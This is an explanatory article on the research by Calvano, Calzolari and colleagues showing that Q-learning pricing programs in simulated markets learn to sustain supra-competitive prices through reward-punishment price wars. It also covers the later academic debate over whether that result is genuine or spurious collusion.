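# Giacomo Calzolari's evidence that pricing algorithms learn to collude

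## Calzolari and the question of algorithmic collusion before 2020

Algorithmic collusion is the possibility that rival firms' pricing programs keep prices high together without being told to and without any communication between the firms. Pricing software is already widely used. By 2015, more than a third of the vendors in a sample of some 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing. For several years economists and lawyers argued over whether such programs could learn to collude, with little evidence on either side. Then Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put simple learning programs into a simulated market and found that they settled on prices well above the competitive level and responded to price cuts with temporary price wars.

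Giacomo Calzolari, one of the paper's four authors, is an Italian economist who works mainly on industrial organisation, the study of how firms compete and how governments regulate them. Calzolari's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate from the University of Toulouse in 2000, under Jean-Charles Rochet, and a post at the University of Bologna from the same year. Much of his earlier work concerned multinational firms, bank supervision and exclusive contracts. In September 2018 he joined the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence, where, according to EUI's *Giacomo Calzolari*, he is now a full-time professor and Provost for Research and External Relations. The University of Bologna's *Giacomo Calzolari* still lists him as a full professor, but one who is no longer active there.

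The project began in Bologna in 2016. *When Computers Collude*, a 2019 Planet Money newsletter from the American broadcaster NPR, describes how Calzolari and his colleague Emilio Calvano rode a scooter across the city to the university's computer science department, talked to artificial intelligence experts there and left with a stack of material to study. With two more economists, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello, they used what they had learned to build a simulated market.

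### How the threat of a price war keeps prices high

In this literature, the competitive price, also called the Bertrand-Nash price, is the price at which no firm gains in a single round by changing its own price. The monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit. At that price, each firm has a reason to undercut the others, because a slightly lower price wins customers from them.

*Algorithmic Pricing*, a 2019 survey of the debate by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, reduces the problem to two firms and two prices. A firm's profit in one round is as follows.

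| | Rival charges low | Rival charges high |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges low | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Firm charges high | 0.25 | 1 |

The low price earns more in that round whatever the rival does. So both firms charge the low price and earn 0.5 each, although they would earn 1 each if both charged the high price.

Undercutting can become unprofitable when the firms set prices repeatedly. Suppose each firm charges the high price if both charged the same price in the last round, and the low price for one round if their prices differed. A firm that undercuts earns 1.25 instead of 1 in that round, a gain of 0.25. In the next round both firms charge the low price, and it earns 0.5 instead of 1. The firm multiplies that loss by its discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to next round's profit relative to this round's. At a discount factor of 0.95, the loss is worth 0.475, nearly twice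 the gain, so undercutting is unprofitable. Below 0.5, undercutting is profitable, and only a longer price war would deter it.

Economists call this pattern of play a reward-punishment scheme. Calzolari and his coauthors, who take their definition from the economist Joseph Harrington, say collusion requires such a scheme, so high prices alone are not enough. The 2019 survey mentions a second-hand book about flies whose price on Amazon climbed to around $24 million, apparently because two sellers' programs each set their price as a multiple of the other's. Such prices grow without limit if the product of the two multiples is greater than one. The book's prices were high, but no threat of punishment sustained them and neither seller was profiting from them.

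In explicit collusion, firms agree on a reward-punishment scheme, for example in a meeting or by email. In tacit collusion, they arrive at one without agreement or communication. Competition law mostly targets agreements, so it generally doesn't prohibit tacit collusion, even though buyers pay the same in both cases. Tacit collusion is harder for firms because they have to settle on the same high price and a workable punishment without talking. They also need memory to detect undercutting, and enough foresight for the threat of a future price war to deter them.

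### How Q-learning works

The programs in the 2020 experiment use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that Watkins proposed in 1989. Calvano and colleagues chose it because computer scientists use it widely, a few parameters describe it completely, and it shares its basic architecture with the programs that have beaten people at Go and chess. The programmer does not give the programs a model of demand or a theory of what rivals will do.

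A Q-learning program keeps a table. Each row is a situation, each column an action, and each cell holds an estimate, the Q-value, of the long-run payoff from taking that action in that situation. In the two-price market, a program that remembers one round faces four situations (both low, both high, and the two mixed cases) and two actions, which makes eight cells. The starting values can be arbitrary. In every round the program finds its current row, picks a price, collects the profit and sees which row it has landed in. It then revises the single cell it has just used:

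new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best next Q)

Here α is the learning rate, the weight on the latest experience; δ is the discount factor; and "best next Q" is the largest value in the new row.

Suppose a program has a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95, and is updating a cell whose value is 5.0. It earns a profit of 0.30 and moves to a row whose highest entry is 5.2. The latest experience is therefore worth 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.2 = 5.24. The cell's new value is 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × 5.24 = 5.036, which is 15 percent of the way from 5.0 to 5.24.

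Nearly all of that 5.24 comes from the future term, which is how the table could come to reflect punishment without anyone programming in price wars. A price cut may bring a good profit today and still end up with a low Q-value if it keeps leading to rows where the rival's price is low.

A program that always chose the price that currently looked best would never discover that another was better, so the programmer makes it explore by sometimes trying prices that look worse. In the simplest version, it picks a price at random with some small probability and otherwise takes the one with the highest Q-value. Exploration reduces profit while it lasts, and learning is slow because each round updates only one cell. With ten prices instead of two, the table has a thousand cells, and the program needs to visit each one many times.

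Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that, under certain conditions, a single Q-learner finds the best policy in an environment whose rules stay fixed. The rules don't stay fixed when a rival is also learning. What a high price earns depends on how the rival responds, and those responses change as the rival fills in its own table and experiments at random. An entry that was accurate ten thousand rounds ago may now be wrong. Calvano and colleagues point out that several Q-learners together may never settle down, and that if they do, they may not have found best responses, the strategies that earn each firm the most given what its rival is doing. Researchers therefore have to run the programs and check the results.

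### Warnings and doubts

Two competition lawyers, Ariel Ezrachi of Oxford and Maurice Stucke of the University of Tennessee, had warned of algorithmic collusion in 2015. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* begins with cases in which people agree to collude and use software to carry out the agreement, as the US Department of Justice alleged that year of poster sellers on Amazon. It then discusses firms that hand their pricing to one common algorithm, and firms that separately program their software to react to rivals in predictable ways. In the hardest case, which Ezrachi and Stucke call the "Autonomous Machine", each firm tells its program only to maximise profit, and the program works out how by experiment. A prosecutor would then find no agreement and no intention to collude.

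Their argument relied heavily on speed. If software matches a discount almost at once, the discounter wins hardly any extra sales and has little reason to cut prices. Ezrachi and Stucke (2017), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, a note for the OECD, expected algorithms to aid collusion only in some markets, chiefly concentrated ones with similar products and visible prices. A common maxim is that tacit collusion is frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. Ezrachi and Stucke thought algorithms might make it feasible with five or six. However, the 2019 survey cites theoretical work by Sannikov and Skrzypacz, who found that quick reactions can undermine collusion when firms see each other's actions only imperfectly, because firms respond to noise.

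Many economists were unconvinced. Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis argued in a presentation that coordination problems "are hard to solve without communication", even in a simple one-shot game. A repeated market has many possible collusive outcomes, and competitors have to settle on one. Ezrachi and Stucke quote and dispute the presentation in *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*. In *Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Collusion*, Schwalbe (2018) drew on laboratory experiments in which exchanging information was vital to collusion in markets with more than two firms. He concluded that algorithmic collusion was not a particularly relevant concern for the time being. In the working-paper version, he advised competition authorities to spend their limited resources on more pressing problems, such as the dominance of large online platforms.

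Ezrachi and Stucke replied that courts and enforcers had long seen durable tacit collusion among ordinary firms, such as petrol stations across the street from each other. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks tacit collusion is impossible, but it provides little evidence about whether programs that start out knowing nothing about their market can learn to collude.

Calvano and colleagues largely agreed with the sceptics about older pricing programs, which estimate demand and then choose the best price against what rivals have recently charged. Milgrom and Roberts had shown in 1990 that in typical pricing games this behaviour leads to prices no higher than the competitive level. Such programs collude only if somebody writes the scheme into the code, and that person faces the same coordination problem as a human manager and leaves evidence behind. The argument did not cover learning programs,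 which need no such instructions.

### A simulation open to two readings

There was some evidence on learning programs, but it was hard to interpret. In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) simulated groups of two to six Q-learning firms over a million rounds. The firms chose how much to produce rather than what to charge, so lower output meant a higher price. Waltman's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*, reprints the results. The table gives average total output at the end of the runs with a learning rate of 0.5. A monopolist would have produced 18.

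| Firms | Competitive output | No memory | Memory, no foresight | Memory and foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 27.0 | 21.5 | 22.9 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 28.8 | 22.1 | 24.1 | 23.8 |
| 5 | 30.0 | 22.2 | 24.4 | 23.6 |
| 6 | 30.9 | 22.6 | 24.7 | 21.9 |

Output fell well below the competitive level in every case. Waltman and Kaymak called this collusion, a term they used for any joint profit above the competitive level. But a firm without memory cannot notice or punish a rival that stops cooperating, and a firm without foresight is not deterred by future punishment. Calvano and colleagues therefore doubted the label, and they described the fall in output as even larger where the programs had neither memory nor foresight. The figures only partly support that description. Memoryless firms produced less than firms with both memory and foresight in markets with four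 or five sellers, about the same with three, and more with two or six. The objection still holds, because output fell by a similar amount even where no threat of punishment could have kept it low.

Waltman and Kaymak had themselves explained why this happens for two memoryless firms with two output levels. Their programs tried an action less often the worse it looked compared with the best one. In their simulated market, each firm earns 144 if both produce 12 units, the competitive level, and 160 if both produce 10. A firm that produces 10 while its rival produces 12 earns 140. At the competitive level, cutting output therefore looks only slightly worse (140 against 144), and sooner or later both firms try it in the same round and earn 160 each. Going back to 12 then looks much worse, because its value in the table is still about 144, so the firms seldom try it again.

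That 144 is out of date because it comes from rounds in which both firms produced 12. A firm that raised its output to 12 while the other stayed at 10 would earn 168, more than its current 160. So the memoryless firms kept prices high because they overlooked a profitable move, though nothing deterred them from making it. The result also depended on how the programs experimented. When they did so at a fixed rate instead, they typically spent most of their time at the competitive level.

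It remained unclear whether firms with memory and foresight kept output low because of a real threat of retaliation or because of the same sort of stale estimate, since average output looks the same in both cases. The answer mattered considerably for policy. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, a post for an Oxford law blog, Calvano and Calzolari set out the sceptics' reasoning that if high prices come from a failure to learn, the problem should fade as the software improves. That reasoning offers no reassurance if high prices come from a threat that works.

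The four economists' first results, published in the 2019 survey, did not settle the matter either. They ran two Q-learning programs, with one round of memory and a discount factor of 0.995, for a million rounds in the two-price market, and repeated this a thousand times. Both programs charged the high price in about 63 percent of all rounds and in 82 percent of the last 100,000. Earlier simulations had typically found only partial collusion, or collusion about 30 percent of the time. In a run they present as representative, it took some 70,000 rounds before the programs' tables showed a higher value for keeping the high price than for undercutting. A working threat would produce that ranking, but so might an outdated entry like those that misled Waltman and Kaymak's firms. And with only one high price available, the programs hardly faced the coordination problem that Kühn and Tadelis had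 in mind. A harder test needed a market with many prices and a way to observe what the programs do after one of them undercuts.

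## The 2020 experiment: design, results and limits

Calvano and colleagues built a market with two firms that had equal costs and sold different versions of a product. In each period, the firms' pricing programs set prices simultaneously, and each program then received its firm's profit. Each program observed only one thing about its rival, the price it had charged in the previous period.

### The simulated market

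The market uses logit demand, a standard way of describing how customers choose between rival products and buying nothing. Firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) ÷ [e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a = 2 measures the quality of the products, and μ = 0.25 measures how different customers find them. Each exponential is a score that falls as the product's price rises. A product's share of customers is its score divided by the sum of all the scores, and the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs 1 to produce, so a firm's profit is (p − 1) × q. If both firms charge 1.78, for example, each product scores e^0.88, or 2.41. Each firm sells 2.41 ÷ 5.82 = 0.414 and earns 0.78 × 0.414 = 0.323.

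Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, a replication of the experiment, put the competitive price in this market at 1.473 and the monopoly price at 1.925. By the formula, each firm earns 0.223 at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues measure the programs' success by where their profit falls between those two figures:

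profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 85 percent therefore means each firm earns about 0.223 + 0.85 × 0.114 = 0.320. Two firms would each earn that much if both charged about 1.77, two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Profit changes little near its peak, so the profit gain makes prices look closer to the monopoly level than they are.

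The programs choose among 15 equally spaced prices, from 1.43 (slightly below the competitive price) to 1.97 (slightly above the monopoly price). Each program bases its choice on the two prices from the previous period, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. Its Q-table holds an estimated long-run payoff for each price in each situation, or 3,375 entries in total. The table starts with the payoffs a firm would earn if its rival picked prices at random. The discount factor is 0.95.

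At first, the programs also pick prices at random. The probability of a random price in period t is e^(−βt), so β controls how quickly exploration fades. In the most closely studied setting, β is 0.000004 and the learning rate is 0.15. About 67 percent of prices are still random after 100,000 periods, and about 2 percent after a million. Through random choices alone, a program visits each entry in its table about 20 times on average.

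A session ends when neither program has changed its preferred price in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions met this condition. The authors ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, to make sure the result did not depend on a lucky choice of values.

### High prices, and what happens without memory or foresight

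The average profit gain ranged from 70 to 90 percent across those combinations and was 85 percent in the main setting. The two programs settled on the same constant price in 28 percent of sessions. In another 37 percent, each kept to a constant price but the two prices differed. In the rest, prices moved in a cycle, usually two periods long.

The authors also tested whether the high prices were a mistake, as they were for the memoryless firms in Waltman and Kaymak's simulation. They froze each program's final strategy in turn and calculated the best possible strategy against it. In about half of the sessions, both programs were playing a best response in the situations they reached. In the rest they were close, and the average shortfall across all sessions was 0.2 percent of the best attainable payoff. The profit gain was also 85 percent in the sessions where both programs were playing best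 responses, so the high prices did not come from the sessions with errors.

The programs did less well in situations they seldom or never reached once they had settled. They almost never learned a best response for all 225 situations. This did not surprise the authors, because the programs learn only by trial and error. The average shortfall across all situations was still under 2 percent.

Next, the authors took away the memory and foresight that collusion requires. Without memory, the programs' profit gain was 18.5 percent. With memory but little foresight (a discount factor of 0.35), it was 16 percent. These figures overstate the remaining market power because the exact competitive price was not among the 15 the programs could choose from. Two firms that both charged the nearest price above it would have a gain of about 12 percent.

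When the authors reduced the discount factor below 0.35, the profit gain rose slightly, although in theory it should have kept falling. They suspect that a lower discount factor also makes the programs overwrite old experience faster, which disrupts learning. Overall, the profit gain still fell as the discount factor fell, as one would expect if the high prices depended on the threat of punishment. Waltman and Kaymak's simulation had not shown this pattern.

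### The forced price-cut test

For more direct evidence, Calzolari and his co-authors waited until the programs had settled on their strategies, then forced one to undercut its rival for a single period. The rival kept playing its learned strategy, and the first program returned to its own in the next period. The researchers recorded both prices until they recovered and calculated whether the cut had been profitable, weighting later profits by the discount factor.

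In this example, both firms charge 1.78, the most common outcome among sessions that ended with a single shared price. The experimenters force one firm to cut its price to 1.58. The profits below follow from the demand formula.

| Period | Price of the firm that cuts | Rival's price | Profit of the firm that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 |
| Forced cut | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.355 |
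| Next period | about 1.54 | about 1.54 | 0.250 |

The cut earns the firm an extra 0.032 once. In the next period the firm earns 0.073 less than it would have at 1.78, a loss worth 0.069 at a discount factor of 0.95, which is more than twice the gain. The firm loses more while prices climb back. Calvano and colleagues report in their online appendix that after this cut, prices took 5.7 periods on average to recover and the firm's discounted profit fell by about 3 percent.

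They repeated the test for every possible price cut. In sessions where the programs had settled on a common price, over 95 percent of cuts were unprofitable, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. Including sessions with unequal prices and cycles lowers the figure slightly. Cutting to the price that earns the most in a single period was unprofitable in 93.6 percent of all sessions.

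The size of the rival's response hardly depended on the size of the cut. Starting from 1.78, the rival dropped its price by about 13 percent whether the first firm had cut to 1.43 or only to 1.74. After a small cut, both prices therefore fell in the next period to well below the level the experimenters had imposed. The authors call this overshooting and consider it important evidence. If the two programs were merely drifting back to their usual prices, one would expect prices to rise from 1.74. Instead they first fell to about 1.55, which a price war easily explains.

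The behaviour of the firm that had made the cut fits this reading too. After a small cut, it lowered its price further as soon as it regained control of it, although the rival's last price had still been high. Calzolari and his co-authors infer that it was anticipating the punishment. Settings with harsher punishments also tended to have higher profit gains (a correlation of 0.76). Later researchers have disputed whether these price movements show a real deterrent, but the movements are easy to reproduce. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, translated the original Fortran program into Python and obtained the same price wars and range of profit gains. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who are among the critics, trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms and found the one-period cut unprofitable in 92 percent of them.

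The programs never learned the grim strategy of textbook theory, in which one price cut ends cooperation for good. Calzolari and his co-authors explain that programs which experiment at random would soon trigger such a punishment by accident and then be stuck in it. The strategies that survived were forgiving. In 92 percent of sessions, the pair returned to its usual prices from each of the 225 situations.

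### Larger and less orderly markets

The authors then changed one feature of the market at a time. The table gives results from their appendix. The third column shows how often the most tempting one-period price cut was unprofitable.

| Market | Profit gain (%) | Sessions in which the cut did not pay (%) | Periods until prices recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting, two firms | 85 | 94 | 6 |
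| Three firms | 64 | 88 | 12 |
| Four firms | 56 | 90 | 18 |
| Random demand, moderate shocks | 80 | 88 | 6 |
| Random demand, larger shocks | 70 | 84 | 6 |
| Third firm enters and leaves at random | 58 | 43 | 10 |
| 50 possible prices | 71 | 93 | 13 |
| 100 possible prices | 70 | 99 | 23 |
| Memory of two periods | 57 | 44 | 24 |

The result for four firms is striking because a common maxim holds that tacit collusion is almost unknown among four or more sellers. The result may understate how much the programs can collude, because the Q-table grows from 3,375 entries with two firms to more than 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stays the same. With three firms, more exploration and a lower learning rate raised the gain from 64 to 75 percent.

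With 100 prices to choose from, the programs still kept 70 percent of the possible gain. This bears on Kühn and Tadelis's objection that competitors cannot coordinate without talking when there are many possible prices. When one firm's unit cost was a quarter of the other's, the programs kept 71 percent of the possible gain. Part of the decline came from how the firms shared the market. Joint profit is highest when the low-cost firm makes most of the sales, but the programs chose prices that gave the high-cost firm a disproportionate share of the benefit.

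Two rows differ considerably from the rest. When a third firm entered and left at random, and when the programs remembered two periods instead of one, the price cut was profitable in more than half of the sessions. Profits were still well above the competitive level, but the threat of retaliation cannot explain all of the excess, so not all of it is collusion as the authors define it. They attribute the weak results to larger tables, which the programs explored too little to fill in, and, for entry and exit, also to the added uncertainty. That is plausible, but it means the case for learned punishment is strongest in small, stable markets.

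### Slow learning and unfamiliar rivals

The experiment's most obvious limit is the length of its sessions, which averaged more than 1.5 million periods in the main setting. If firms changed their prices every five minutes, that would be about 14 years. Calvano and colleagues deliberately chose a slow method and left the speed of collusion as an open problem. They also note that profits began to rise long before the programs settled, and that a "period" can be very short in financial markets.

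Firms could in principle avoid the wait by training their software in a simulation first. To test how much of this training would carry over, the authors took programs that had already learned to collude and paired them with partners from other sessions. They switched off exploration but let the programs keep updating their tables. The profit gain dropped at once from 85 to about 20 percent, roughly what programs without memory achieve. So each program had mostly learned how to deal with one particular rival, and little of what it had learned helped against a new one.

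The new pairs recovered, however, in less than a tenth of the time the original training had taken, though with a somewhat lower profit gain. When the researchers switched exploration back on, the gain returned to 84 percent.

The programs in every session were also all Q-learners, and this similarity may make coordination easier. Giving the two programs different learning rates or exploration speeds lowered the gain only to between 77 and 82 percent, but competing firms in real markets may use quite different types of software.

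The firms also did not choose how their programs explored. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, lets them choose, using simpler Q-learners without memory. Each firm then has a reason to make its program explore more than is best for the two together, because the extra exploration helps it exploit the other. This reduces joint profit, but not to the competitive level.

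Finally, the market is highly stylised. Calzolari and his co-authors tested each complication separately. They left out lasting changes in a single firm's costs or demand, which could matter a good deal. A firm whose costs have fallen has an innocent reason to cut its price, and a rival that cannot see those costs does not know whether to retaliate.

### When firms cannot see what their rivals did

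The four economists studied a related difficulty in a second paper, *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), in which firms choose how much to produce and then see only the market price. Demand is random, so a low price may mean that the rival has produced more than its collusive share or that customers are buying less.

Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed this problem in 1984. If firms ignore low prices, any of them can cheat and blame weak demand, but if they respond with a price war, they will sometimes start one when nobody has cheated. Green and Porter showed that collusion can survive if firms keep output low while the price stays above a threshold and start a temporary price war when it falls below. These price wars make collusion less profitable than it would be if firms could see each other's actions.

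In the simulated version, the price equals a demand level minus the two firms' total output, and production costs nothing. Demand is 290 or 310 with equal probability. At the average demand of 300, competing firms each produce 100 units and earn 10,000, while perfectly colluding firms each produce 75 units and earn 11,250. The programs choose among 15 output levels from 70 to 105. If a firm produces 80 units and the price is 135, its rival may have produced either 75 units when demand was 290 or 95 units when demand was 310.

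Each program remembers only the last price. There are 37 possible prices, so its table has 37 × 15 = 555 entries. The authors kept the 2020 experiment's learning rate, exploration speed, discount factor and stopping rule, and again ran 1,000 sessions.

Because the programs remembered only the last price, they could not tell how long a price war had lasted. Under Green and Porter's strategy, a price war keeps the price below the threshold, so with such a short memory it would never end. The programs instead learned responses that faded gradually. On average, they answered a low price by raising output, but not by enough to keep the price as low as it had been, so the next price was a little higher and the next response a little milder, until output was back at its usual level. When Calzolari and colleagues forced one program to overproduce, the other raised its output too, and both then gradually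 returned to their earlier levels. The response was weaker when demand was high, because the resulting price could also have been caused by low demand.

The average profit gain was 76 percent. The authors ran the same market in four versions to work out how much of the shortfall came from poor information.

| What the programs observe | Profit gain, fixed demand (%) | Profit gain, random demand (%) |
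|---|---|---|
| Both firms' past outputs | 84.2 | 79.7 |
| Past price only | 89.6 | 76.3 |

Random demand lowered the gain by 4.4 points when the programs could see past outputs, and by 13.4 points when they could see only the price. The authors estimate that imperfect monitoring lowered the gain by the difference, 8.9 points. They had to subtract because seeing only the price helped when demand was fixed. A program could then work out its rival's output from the price, and it had a smaller table to learn.

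The gain was 73 percent with three firms and 67 percent with four. Switching partners had a smaller effect than in the 2020 experiment. The gain fell from 75 to about 40 percent but was above 60 percent again within a few thousand periods.

Larger demand shocks had more effect. With five demand levels between 250 and 350 and a wider choice of outputs, the profit gain was still 72 percent, but the estimated reduction due to imperfect monitoring doubled to about 18 percentage points. That estimate is rougher because the fixed-demand figures it uses are identical to those from the first comparison and apparently come from the narrower range of outputs. The programs' average strategy also changed. They hardly reacted to price changes while the price stayed fairly high, and raised output only after a large fall.

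## Do the algorithms really collude? Challenges and replies, 2021 to 2026

The 2020 paper based its claim of collusion on two kinds of evidence. Programs without memory or foresight priced close to the competitive level, and when the researchers forced a firm to undercut its rival for one period, the firm usually lost money by doing so. Critics have since attacked both. They accept that the programs end up charging high prices, but they doubt that the threat of retaliation keeps prices high.

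### High prices without a threat

In 2021 John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes published *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, in which two Q-learning programs sold an identical product. Each unit cost 2 to produce, and customers would buy at any price below 10. The programs had no memory, so the only equilibrium was to charge about 2, but they settled on prices well above that.

The three economists also tested programs that learned differently. An ordinary Q-learner revises only the value of the price it has just charged, which they call asynchronous learning. A synchronous program also works out what it would have earned at other prices and revises those values at the same time. The synchronous programs soon reached the competitive price, which suggested that the asynchronous programs charged high prices because they had failed to learn something. The 2020 experiment had also used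 asynchronous programs, so its result might have come from the same failure.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) explain how such a mistake can last. They studied memoryless programs in a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the two-price market in the 2019 survey.

That market's payoffs illustrate the process. While both programs charge the high price, each earns 1 and estimates that the high price is worth about 1. Eventually one of them tries the low price, earns 1.25 and switches to it. The other then does badly at the high price and soon switches too, so each earns only 0.5, and their estimates of the low price fall towards 0.5. Because they now seldom try the high price, their estimates of it stay closer to 1, as they were when both charged it. Both programs therefore return to the high price, and the cycle repeats.

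Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The programs experiment independently, but their errors are linked because each one's profit depends on both prices. The cycle occurs only if the programs update values more slowly for seldom-used prices than for regularly used ones. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that coupling can sustain, without any punishment, the high prices that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes observed.

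### The authors' reply: inflated starting values

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied within months in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021). They traced the high prices to the way Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had made their programs explore, and developed the argument in *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023).

The puzzling programs always picked the price with the highest estimated value, never one at random. Their initial estimates were far above any profit the market could yield. Each price they tried earned less than estimated, so they lowered its estimate and moved on to another, until the estimates matched the profits they were earning. This is called optimistic initialisation. Sutton and Barto warn against it in changing environments in their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and a market is always changing when rivals are learning too.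 The programs of 2020 had instead started from neutral values and explored at random.

The four economists compared the two methods by adapting their own code to a market much like the one in the challenge. The products were identical, each unit cost 1, and customers would pay up to 2. The programs chose among 15 prices, and the economists averaged the results of 1,000 simulations for each setting.

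With random exploration, programs without memory almost always settled on about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With 100 possible prices, their prices were almost exactly at cost. Programs that remembered one period also priced competitively if they gave little weight to future profit. Prices rose as that weight increased, and the programs with the highest weight earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit. With optimistic initialisation, prices were high even when the programs had no memory or gave future profit very little weight.

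The forced price-cut test gave a matching result. Programs that had explored at random punished the cut, but memoryless or short-sighted programs with optimistic starting values did not. The authors call the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious, because the programs in the second case have missed a profitable price cut.

They also had an answer to the other findings. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had found that adding random exploration lowered prices. The cycles that Banchio and Mantegazza describe also occur only when random exploration is limited. Programs that explore more, or start from neutral values, learn to undercut. Synchronous programs need information about the market to work out what other prices would have earned. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had also programmed theirs to assume that rivals would behave competitively, and these programs still learned genuine collusion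 where it was feasible.

The reply is convincing about the mistake it examines. If inflated starting values had caused the 2020 result, removing memory or foresight should have made little difference, but it made a large one. But algorithms can reach high prices without threats in other ways. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026) tested several simple learning methods that do not track rivals' past prices. Most reached the competitive price or one next to it. The exception was UCB, which favours prices it has seldom tried. It kept prices high only when all the sellers used the same version, and the effect weakened with more than three sellers.

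### Price wars after a price rise

Calzolari and his coauthors relied partly on the forced price-cut test to distinguish genuine from spurious collusion. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, report that aggressive price wars follow price rises as well as price cuts. They also found that programs sometimes settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and then punish departures from them.

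This is odd behaviour for a cartel. Suppose both firms in the 2020 market charge 1.78 and one raises its price to the monopoly level of 1.925. By the demand formula, its rival's profit rises from 0.323 to about 0.395, so the rival has no obvious reason to discourage the price increase.

Calzolari and his coauthors replied in 2023 that this was still genuine collusion. Under the textbook grim strategy, for example, firms punish any departure from the agreed price, even an increase. Epivent and Lambin also accept that the behaviour is "admissible in equilibrium". But Calzolari's team found it puzzling that programs would learn it by trial and error, and said the subject deserved further research.

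Their answer is correct as theory, but it is in some tension with an article they had published in *Science* in 2020 with the economist Joseph Harrington. That article listed a stronger reaction to price cuts than to price rises as a mark of collusion. The programs do react this way. In the online appendix to the 2020 paper on the original experiment, Calvano and colleagues had reported that punishment was harshest after large cuts and milder after rises. But the difference seems to be small. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment, the rival lowered its price by about 0.30 after a cut and about 0.27 after a rise.

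### What the programs' strategies contain

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced the market to two prices, which let them characterise the equilibria that contain a reward-punishment scheme and check whether the programs had learned one. The programs did not do so systematically, and many of the high prices came from other strategies. The paper also showed that strategies without such a scheme can produce the same fall and recovery in prices after a forced cut, so that pattern alone is not enough to establish collusion.

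Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin questioned whether a one-period price cut could reveal a punishment scheme, and suggested that too little exploration was one cause of what they called "seemingly collusive outcomes". In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn paired programs from separate training sessions, with learning switched off. On average, the programs went back to competitive prices. The economists concluded that each program had adapted too closely to its training partner. But when they let programs set prices based only on their own last price, collusion carried over to new partners.

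Some evidence from simple markets supports the original reading. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) found that Q-learning programs learned to punish price deviations, in a market simple enough for their strategies to be legible. The most successful programs learned "win-stay lose-shift", which means repeating what worked and changing after a bad result. In the two-price market of the 2019 survey, that rule amounts to a one-round price war after any undercutting, which deters patient firms from undercutting. So Q-learning can produce real collusion, and the open question is how often it does so in a richer market.

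### An audit of 1,024 pairs

For a conference in November 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran many of these tests on one set of programs. They trained 1,024 pairs in the 15-price market of the 2020 experiment, for two million periods each, and then froze the programs' strategies. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. On average, it gained the firm 0.035 in discounted profit at once and lost it 0.208 afterwards.

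The test they consider pivotal is the recovery after a price war. In 914 pairs, or 89 percent, prices settled into the same long-run pattern from all 225 possible starting points. Such a pair recovers from any disturbance, whether or not anyone has cheated. For comparison, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled tables with random numbers, and even these returned to their earlier prices in 70 percent of trials, although they took about 14 periods instead of five. The recovery is therefore weak evidence of a punishment scheme.

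It is not evidence against one either. The 2020 paper itself reported such a recovery in 92 percent of sessions, as part of how the programs restart cooperation. Theory supports that view. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, examined all 101 equilibria in a version of the market with only three prices. In the collusive examples they describe, firms that charge anything other than the collusive prices first drop to the lowest price together and then return to the collusive one. Prices therefore recover from every starting point, yet deviating is unprofitable. In one example, the firms start a price war even when one of them has raised its price. So neither the universal recovery nor the reaction to price rises rules out deterrence.

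Eschenbaum and Meylahn also trained 1,800 pairs of algorithms in the 15-price market. The more profitable pairs tended to take longer routes back to their usual prices and to pass through a common bottleneck, as the collusive equilibria do. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.67 in size. We would expect this if many pairs had learned something like a punishment phase, but it does not show that the punishment is sufficient.

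The audit also confirmed that the programs' high prices mostly disappear when they are paired with new partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use a price index on which 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The original pairs averaged 0.669. When the researchers froze the programs, so that they could no longer learn, and paired ones from different training runs, the index fell to 0.134. The 2020 programs had recovered from a similar collapse only because they kept learning.

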